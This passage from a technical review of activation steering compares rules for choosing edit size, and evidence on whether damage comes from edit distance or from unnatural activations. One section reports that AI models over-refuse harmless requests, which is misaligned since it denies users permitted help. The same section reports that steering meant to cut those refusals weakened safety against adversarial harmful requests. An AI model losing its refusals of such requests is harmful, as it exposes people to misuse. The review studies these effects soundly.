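In every model, the share of under-steered answers fell as the edit grew, and the share of over-steered ones rose. The success rate rose and then fell, unlike the S-shaped curve for the concept alone, because a success also requires a coherent answer. Overall success rates were low, ranging from 11% in Qwen3-1.7B to 23% in Gemma-2-2B, both with the probe's direction. These rates appear to pool all edit sizes, many of which were far too small or too large, so they understate the success rate at a well-chosen size. Edits for formatting, such as adding emojis or writing in capitals, succeeded less often than edits for style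 or persona.

The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts, and for some it was so narrow that a small increase took answers from under-steered to over-steered. The range also varied between prompts, but less. In Qwen and Gemma, edits along a probe's weights needed strengths about 20 times larger than edits along the mean difference. Some of that gap may come from the scale of the vectors, because the strength multiplies the raw vector.

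Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome of an edit from the hidden states of the first few generated tokens. It detected about 90% of over-steered answers but often misclassified successful ones as under-steered. A researcher could use such a classifier to stop generating a damaged answer early.

They used it to choose a strength for each pair of prompt and concept. The search ranked the strengths by predicted success, generated full answers for up to 20 of them and stopped at the first success. It found a successful answer for about 98% of the pairs where any tested strength worked, and generated about 11% as many tokens as a full search. It also did clearly better than the single strength per concept that had worked best on the training prompts. Part of that advantage comes from having up to 20 attempts at each answer instead of one, so the comparison doesn't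 show how well a rule that sets one size per input in advance would do.

### Invented facts and repetition in summaries

A coherent answer can still be false. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) looked for this kind of error in summaries, which they could compare with the original texts. They edited thirteen models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. Each edit was between −5 and 5 times the mean difference for sentiment, toxicity, readability or topic.

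Quality fell substantially in all models once the multiplier exceeded 2 in either direction, though larger models tolerated larger edits. The summaries first began to include invented facts that suited the edit. For example, models steered toward a positive tone sometimes reported good events that were not in the article. At larger sizes, the summaries turned into repeated strings of words associated with the concept. Edits for sentiment led to more invented facts than edits for readability, which mainly change the style.

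The useful range was especially narrow for toxicity, which safety training had taught the models to avoid. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, quality dropped at multipliers above 1, but toxic language appeared only from about 2. No multiplier reliably produced a coherent toxic summary. For topic, the score for the intended effect rose up to a multiplier of 2 but was lower at 5, where the text had broken down.

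Asking for the property in the prompt as well can make a large edit unnecessary. In Gemma 3 12B, an edit of half the mean difference combined with a matching prompt changed sentiment about as much as an edit of 1.5 times the mean difference alone. If damage grows with the square of the edit's size, the smaller edit does a ninth of the damage. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best balance between control and quality, but also that prompting increased the damage at a given edit size, so the actual reduction is less than ninefold.

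They also tried skipping some tokens. Before each new token, they measured how far the hidden state already lay along the line between the two groups' averages, and they left it alone if it was beyond the average for texts with the property. In Gemma 3 4B, this did less damage than editing every token, but it also weakened the intended effect in most cases, so editing some of the skipped tokens had apparently contributed to that effect.

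### Damage that general tests miss

The two-step search limits the rise in average loss, and many studies check an edited model on general benchmarks. Goyal and Daumé argue in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that neither is enough. They distinguish efficacy (whether an edit changes the intended behaviour) from specificity (whether it leaves everything else alone). General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity covers behaviour closely related to the target, and robust specificity covers whether that related behaviour is also preserved on unusual or adversarial inputs.

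Goyal and Daumé tested five editing methods on excessive refusal, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as one for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play. The edits were meant to reduce these refusals while preserving refusals of harmful requests.

Every edit made the models answer more of the harmless requests on one benchmark, with gains of 4 to 32 percentage points, but all five methods also made all four models less safe on harmful requests written to get around the safety training. Most of the edits look precise on the other measures. Four of the methods lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 7 points, and often by 2 or less, and safety scores on ordinary harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 points. With the fifth method, a vector trained directly on example answers, Qwen-7B lost 29 points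 on MMLU and most of its fluency.

One of the methods makes its direction perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusals. In the linear sketch from the first section, an edit of any size along this direction can't affect those refusals. In practice, the edit preserved them well on ordinary requests but weakened them on adversarial ones. A direction estimated from ordinary requests may not be the one that matters for unusual inputs.

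Goyal and Daumé compared methods rather than edit sizes, so their results don't show how this damage grows. But most of these edits would have stayed within a limit on the change in average loss or MMLU score, so a researcher who wants to protect a particular behaviour has to test that behaviour at each candidate size, on difficult inputs as well as typical ones.

### The cost of each rule when damage grows with the square

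We can compare the rules for choosing a size by the total damage each one does. If the damage to each X-ray is proportional to t², with the same factor for all three, then a rule's total damage is proportional to the sum of its squared edit sizes.

| Rule | Edit to A | Edit to B | Edit to C | Sum of t² | Final probability, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
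| Target confidence of 0.95 | 0.99 | 2.19 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| Median score of fractured X-rays | 1.80 | 3.00 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.999 and 0.999 |
| One shift that brings all three to 0.95 or more | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 14.4 | 0.9999 and 0.95 |
| AlterRep with α = 4 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 4.20 | 85.6 | above 0.999 for both |

Bringing all three X-rays to a probability of at least 0.95 causes total damage of 5.8 if each gets its own edit size and 14.4 if all get the same shift. Leaving C alone accounts for 4.8 of the difference, and giving A a shorter edit accounts for 3.8. So more than half of the reduction requires only deciding whether to edit each X-ray. A rule that applied the full shift of 2.19 to A and B and skipped C would cause total damage of 9.6.

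AlterRep is expensive here because it multiplies the starting distance, and the square magnifies the effect on B.

As long as the probe is right and damage grows with distance, choosing a separate size for each input does no more damage than a single fixed shift, because no input moves farther than it would under the fixed shift. The size of the advantage depends on how damage grows. If it were proportional to t, the damage would be 3.2 with separate sizes and 6.6 with the fixed shift. If edits smaller than 2.5 did no damage, both methods would be harmless, and the fixed shift would be simpler.

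The comparison also assumes that every X-ray has to reach the target. If only the average matters, a fixed shift does less damage, as in the earlier argument for one size. Moving all three X-rays by 1.06, the average size of the separate edits, raises their average score by the same amount and reduces the total damage from 5.8 to 3.4. X-ray A then reaches a probability of 0.96, but B reaches only 0.06. This might suit someone who wants a model to sound slightly more cheerful across thousands of answers, but not a doctor who is correcting the finding in one patient's X-ray.

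Errors in the probe reduce the advantage further. Suppose B's evidence for a fracture warrants a score of −8, but the probe gives −2. B then gets the edit meant for A, which is 1.2 too short, and ends with a true score of about −3. The sum of squares falls, so the rule appears to do less damage even though it fails to correct B. An error in the other direction causes unnecessary damage. If the probe gave C a score of −7 instead of 7, C would move by 1.99 when it needed no edit.

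A researcher can protect against such errors by adding a margin to every edit. If the probe's scores may be wrong by up to 5 points, the margin has to be 5/‖w‖ = 1. A then moves by 1.99 and B by 3.19, and even C has to move by 0.19. The squares of these distances add up to 14.2, almost the same total as for the fixed shift. If she found the fixed shift of 2.19 by testing the network's outputs, it needs no margin for the probe's errors, so it would have the lower total if those errors were larger. Separate sizes would still have the lower total with a more accurate probe, or with many inputs like C that are far from needing an edit.

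## Whether distance or unusual activations cause the damage

The comparison above was based on the assumption that damage depends on how far a hidden state moves, but researchers disagree about this. Some think distance itself causes the damage, because a longer edit changes the input to later layers more. Others think the damage comes from hidden states that the network never produces on real inputs, because its later layers never learned to process them. If the second view is right, a longer edit that ends among states the network does produce on real inputs can be safer than a shorter one that ends outside them.

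*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that unusual activations cause the damage. It supposes that natural hidden states lie near a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold, that larger edits move states farther from this surface on average, and that moving away from it accounts for most of the lost capability.

With a single direction, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a large enough t makes the edit longer and the edited state more unusual. Separating them requires comparing edits that have the same effect on the target concept but differ in length or in how natural the edited states are. If the effects differ, one edit may do more damage only because it changes the target concept more.

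### The shortest edit relative to the data's spread

A move of one unit is ordinary along a direction in which natural hidden states have variance 4, but very large along one in which they have variance 0.01. The Mahalanobis length of an edit d accounts for this by measuring distance in standard deviations. It equals √(d·Σ⁻¹d), where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural hidden states.

To reach the probe boundary with the smallest Mahalanobis length, we minimise (h' − h)·Σ⁻¹(h' − h) subject to w·h' + b = 0. The Lagrange argument is the same as for the minimal edit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

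2Σ⁻¹(h' − h) + λw = 0, so h' = h − (λ/2)Σw.

The constraint then gives λ = 2s/(w·Σw), and

h' = h − s·Σw/(w·Σw).

The state therefore moves along Σw instead of w. In the X-ray example, suppose the two entries of h are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1, and the average state is (0, 0). Then Σw = (12, 4) and w·Σw = 52.

| Input A | Minimal edit | Covariance-weighted edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.46, 0.15) |
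| Euclidean length | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis length | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the average afterward | 1.59 | 1.39 |

Both edits bring the probe score to zero. The covariance-weighted edit is 22% longer in Euclidean distance, but it leaves A about as typical as before (1.41), while the minimal edit makes A less typical.

The formula uses Σ rather than its inverse, so it works even with fewer examples than dimensions. The edit then moves the hidden state only along directions in which those examples vary.

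If the two groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear probe has weights w proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean difference. Σw is then proportional to δ, so the covariance-weighted edit moves the hidden state along the mean difference. If the boundary also passes through the overall average, this edit is the same as the LEACE edit. Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference often steers better than probe weights at the same level of side effect, which therefore fits the natural-states view. Their finding also fits the distance view, because the mean difference may lie closer to the gradient of the output margin, in which case a shorter edit is enough.

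A typical hidden state can still be the wrong one for a given input. In this example, the most typical state on the boundary is the average, but moving every X-ray's hidden state there would erase all the differences between patients.

In the linear sketch from the first section, an edit d changes an output with weights q by q·d, however unusual the edited state is. An output that depends only on the first entry changes by 0.24 under the minimal edit and 0.46 under the covariance-weighted one. For an output that depends only on the second entry, the changes are 0.32 and 0.15 respectively. If several outputs matter, let M be the average of the matrices qqᵀ. The average squared damage is then d·Md, and the least damaging edit runs along M⁻¹w. This is the minimal edit if M is a multiple of the identity and the covariance-weighted edit if M is a multiple of Σ⁻¹. So the covariance-weighted edit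 is best if the outputs are least sensitive to the directions in which the data vary most. Otherwise, the only reason to prefer it would be that later layers work poorly on unfamiliar states.

### When the data curve

A covariance matrix describes the data as an ellipsoid, but natural states may lie on a curve. Suppose the states for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday is 1.95 long and passes within 0.22 of the centre, where there are no natural states. The path around the circle is 2.69 long and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

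*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along a fitted manifold with steering along a straight line, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the manifold shifted the model's probability steadily from each day to the next, while steering along the line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved edits help most where the manifold is strongly curved. These results concern how well an edit controls the target. They don't test whether the curved path, which is longer, changes other outputs less than the straight one when both have the same effect on the target.

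### Edited states outside the original range

Laguna and colleagues plotted hidden states from their synthetic dataset before and after concept edits, along the two directions in which the states varied most. The edited states mostly stayed among the originals when λ, the weight on matching the wanted concept values, was 0.2, but many lay outside when λ was 0.4. The researchers advise tuning λ if the edited states need to remain plausible.

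The edits at λ = 0.4 were also stronger, so the comparison does not hold the effect equal. The plots also do not show any harm. On the same dataset, corrections became more effective as λ rose to 3.2, so the later layers could still use states outside the usual range. Unusual values in all the other directions might also not appear in the plots, even at λ = 0.2.

Another experiment used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between h and h', instead of Euclidean distance. Cosine distance penalises changes to a hidden state's direction but not to its length. In networks without fine-tuning, corrections helped visibly less than with Euclidean distance on the synthetic data, and they slightly lowered the AUROC on animal photographs. Fine-tuned networks benefited as much as with Euclidean distance.

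The weaker results may mean that changes in length do harm, but the two distances also have different scales. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, and turning a state by a small angle θ (in radians) gives a distance of only about θ²/2. The same λ can therefore allow very different edits. Laguna and colleagues used the same concept values under both distances but did not match the edits' effects on the probe.

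### Stopping at the edge of the natural range

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, turn the natural-states view into a rule for choosing the edit size. They record hidden states from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. They keep the principal components that account for 40% of the variance, compute each state's Mahalanobis distance from the group's average and take the 95th percentile as the limit. For each token, they solve a quadratic equation to find the largest edit along the mean difference that keeps the state within this limit. If no edit does, they use the one that comes closest.

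Suppose the hidden states for X-rays with fractures are normally distributed around (1, 1) with the covariance used above, and the mean difference points along u. In two dimensions, the limit is 2.45.

| Input | Score before | Edit size | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2.96 | 12.8 |
| B | −8 | 1.86 | 1.3 |
| C | 7 | 2.86 | 21.3 |

These edits are much larger than the minimum. A would be most typical of fractured X-rays after an edit of 0.62, but the rule moves it almost five times that distance, to the far edge of the group. C moves almost as far as A, even though it already has the concept.

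The researchers tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their rule ranked first on average for changing behaviour, both in single-token answers and in longer texts. They ran each method at its own strength, so most comparisons are between methods with unequal effects. In the longer texts, however, a fixed shift came within one percentage point of the rule's effect in four combinations of model and behaviour. The table gives the rule's result first in each cell. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

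| Behaviour and model | Unwanted answers corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma-2-2B | 92% / 93% | 7.85 / 6.86 |
| Refusal, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78% / 79% | 3.37 / 3.21 |
| Refusal, Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% / 98% | 4.39 / 3.54 |
| Short-term reward, Gemma-2-2B | 22% / 22% | 3.98 / 4.26 |

The fixed shift produced more predictable text in three of the four pairs. These pairs matched by chance, and perplexity measures only one kind of damage, but the results give little support to the idea that keeping states in the natural range protects the text.

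MERA's rule did much worse on refusal, with perplexities above 13 in four of the six models. Vogels and colleagues suggest that repeated strong edits drove the hidden states out of distribution. But in Gemma-2-2B, MERA's average edit was more than twice as large as that of their own method, so distance could explain the high perplexities equally well. They also calibrated MERA's threshold on spam detection and reused it for refusal, whereas Hedström and colleagues calibrate it separately for each task.

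Their limit also covers only part of the hidden state. The discarded components hold 60% of the variance, and an edit can make them arbitrarily unusual without exceeding the limit.

### Removing a concept along the manifold

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) more explicitly tests the hypothesis that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on the manifold of natural states preserve other concepts better.

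Their method erases a concept in many small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient of a nonlinear probe and finds the natural states nearest to the edited one. It keeps only the part of the gradient along the main directions in which those neighbours vary, and multiplies each remaining component by the neighbours' spread in that direction. It also limits the step to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. Every eight steps, it trains a new probe to find what information remains. The covariance-weighted edit is similar but multiplies by the variance instead of the spread, so it gives more weight to high-variance directions.

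The tests covered 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), as well as 40 attributes of face photographs. For each target, the researchers chose other concepts to preserve, such as a person's profession when erasing gender. They fixed how much accuracy could be lost on these control concepts, then measured how much better than a constant guess a new probe could still predict the target. This compares edits at equal damage instead of equal effect, which is an equally good basis for comparison because an edit that removes more at the same damage should do less damage for the same removal.

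They compared their best version with one that followed the full gradient, to isolate the effect of the manifold constraint. The table covers the 39 combinations of language model and concept. Each cell gives the accuracy above a constant guess, in percentage points, followed in parentheses by how many combinations stayed within the permitted loss.

| Permitted loss on control concepts | With the constraint | Without it |
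|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33) | 5.7 (20) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37) | 9.8 (30) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38) | 10.0 (32) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39) | 9.8 (33) |

The difference is large, but distance may explain it. The version without the constraint also lacked the limit on each step and used the constrained version's average step multiplier, 29.31, for every input. The constrained method applies its multiplier to the state's component along the edit direction, so equal multipliers don't give equal distances. Suppose two states have components of 0.02 and 1, and each moves the maximum distance of 1. Their multipliers are 50 and 1, which average 25.5. Applying 25.5 to both would move the first state 0.51 and the second 25.5. The unconstrained edits may therefore have been much longer for some inputs. Running both versions with the same distance limit for each input would show whether distance explains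 the difference.

Avitan and colleagues also measured the control concepts with probes and did not run the rest of the network on the edited states. A probe may still detect a person's profession in a state that the later layers can no longer use properly.

### Inputs unlike the training examples

The hidden state may also be unusual before the edit. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, weaken edits on prompts that differ from the examples used to derive the edit. They rescale hidden states to length one and find the way to move the undesired examples to the desired ones that deviates least from random motion. This gives each state its own direction, toward nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones. The edit then restores the state's original length.

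The same calculation measures how well the examples cover a new prompt. A gate compares this measure with its values on reference prompts. If a fraction r of the reference prompts have better coverage than the new one, the gate multiplies the edit by

min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)),

where p is a chosen cutoff. With p = 0.9, a prompt at r = 0.95 gets half the usual edit, and one with worse coverage than every reference prompt gets none.

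The researchers derived edits from TruthfulQA and tested whether the models could still answer MMLU questions and school mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, they gave four steering methods a simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples. With this gate, all four methods scored close to the unedited model on both tests but lost 1.8 to 4.5 points on the combined TruthfulQA score.

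The comparison didn't match the edits for effect, and the gate reduces both how far the hidden state moves and how unusual the resulting activations are. If the gate classifies a mathematics problem as unfamiliar and barely edits its hidden state, we would expect little damage whether distance or unusual activations are the cause. The result supports leaving unfamiliar inputs alone, but it doesn't show what makes an applied edit harmful.

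### Turning a hidden state without changing its length

Dalili and colleagues preserve the hidden state's length because they found that length varied little between prompts in the four models they tested. *Spherical Steering* also rotates hidden states toward a target direction, and reports better multiple-choice results than adding a vector, with no loss of quality in open-ended text. If unnatural lengths cause damage, rotation should do less damage than addition.

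Aparin and Gaintseva tested this at equal concept scores, which makes their analysis the closest to a direct test of the dispute. They define the concept score as the cosine between the hidden state and the concept direction u. Let r now be the state's length, c its current cosine and γ the target cosine. Adding a multiple of u reaches the target when

t = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

A rotation reaches the same direction while keeping the length at r. For a state of length 1 at right angles to u, the edits are:

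| Target cosine γ | Distance by addition | Length after addition | Distance by rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.76 |

At high targets, rotation did more damage than addition across seven models and four datasets. It raised perplexity on ordinary text much more and lowered MMLU accuracy further. Both explanations would lead us to expect less damage from rotation, because it moves the hidden state a shorter distance and preserves its natural length. Performance on the target task was similar on average, though it varied between models and datasets. At low targets, the two methods differed little.

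The researchers then rotated states to the same target and multiplied their lengths by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. At γ = 0.7, increasing the length by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while results on the target tasks stayed within about 2.5 points. For the state in the table, this edit moves it a distance of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the plain rotation. The longer edit therefore did less damage with a similar effect on the target tasks, even though it gave the state a less natural length.

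They suggest that a longer state has more capacity to hold other information alongside the concept. But lengthening a state doesn't change the proportion of it that points along u, and transformer layers rescale their inputs, so the next layer receives much the same input either way. That layer's output is then a smaller share of the longer state and changes its direction less, so the extra length may work by reducing the effect of later layers' responses to the edit.

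Another comparison in the same experiments shows that length isn't always important. When the researchers added one fixed vector to every state, restoring the original lengths afterward made little difference. Turning every state by the same angle instead raised perplexity much more at high targets, even though the average cosine was the same and the lengths were again unchanged. The damage therefore depends on how an edit affects individual tokens as well as on its average strength.

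### Equal distances in different directions

Another experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva held nearly everything but direction constant. They started from a rotated state and turned the part perpendicular to u toward a new direction, which kept the state's length and concept score the same. The new direction was also perpendicular to the original state, so the Euclidean distance between the edited and original states depended only on the angle of the turn, not on which new direction they chose.

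Perplexity generally rose as the angle grew. The increase was smallest for random directions, larger for directions related to other concepts, and largest for the principal components, along which the data vary most. Distance can't explain these differences. Covariance-weighted distance predicts the opposite order because, by that measure, a move along a principal component is less unusual than an equally long move in a random direction.

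This is probably because directions with high variance carry information the network uses. Moving along one can produce a state that would be natural for another text but wrong for the one the model is reading. In the linear sketch, M would then be large in the directions where Σ is large, but the covariance-weighted edit is best when M is small there. For input A, that edit nearly doubles the movement along the high-variance entry, from 0.24 to 0.46, and could do more damage if other diagnoses depend on that entry.

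The experiment used strong edits at one layer per model, so smaller edits or other layers might behave differently. To choose between the minimal and covariance-weighted edits for a particular network, a researcher can scale each to change the output margin by the same amount, then compare the changes in the other outputs. She can also estimate M from the gradients of those outputs and use M⁻¹w, which does not assume that either short or natural edits are safe.
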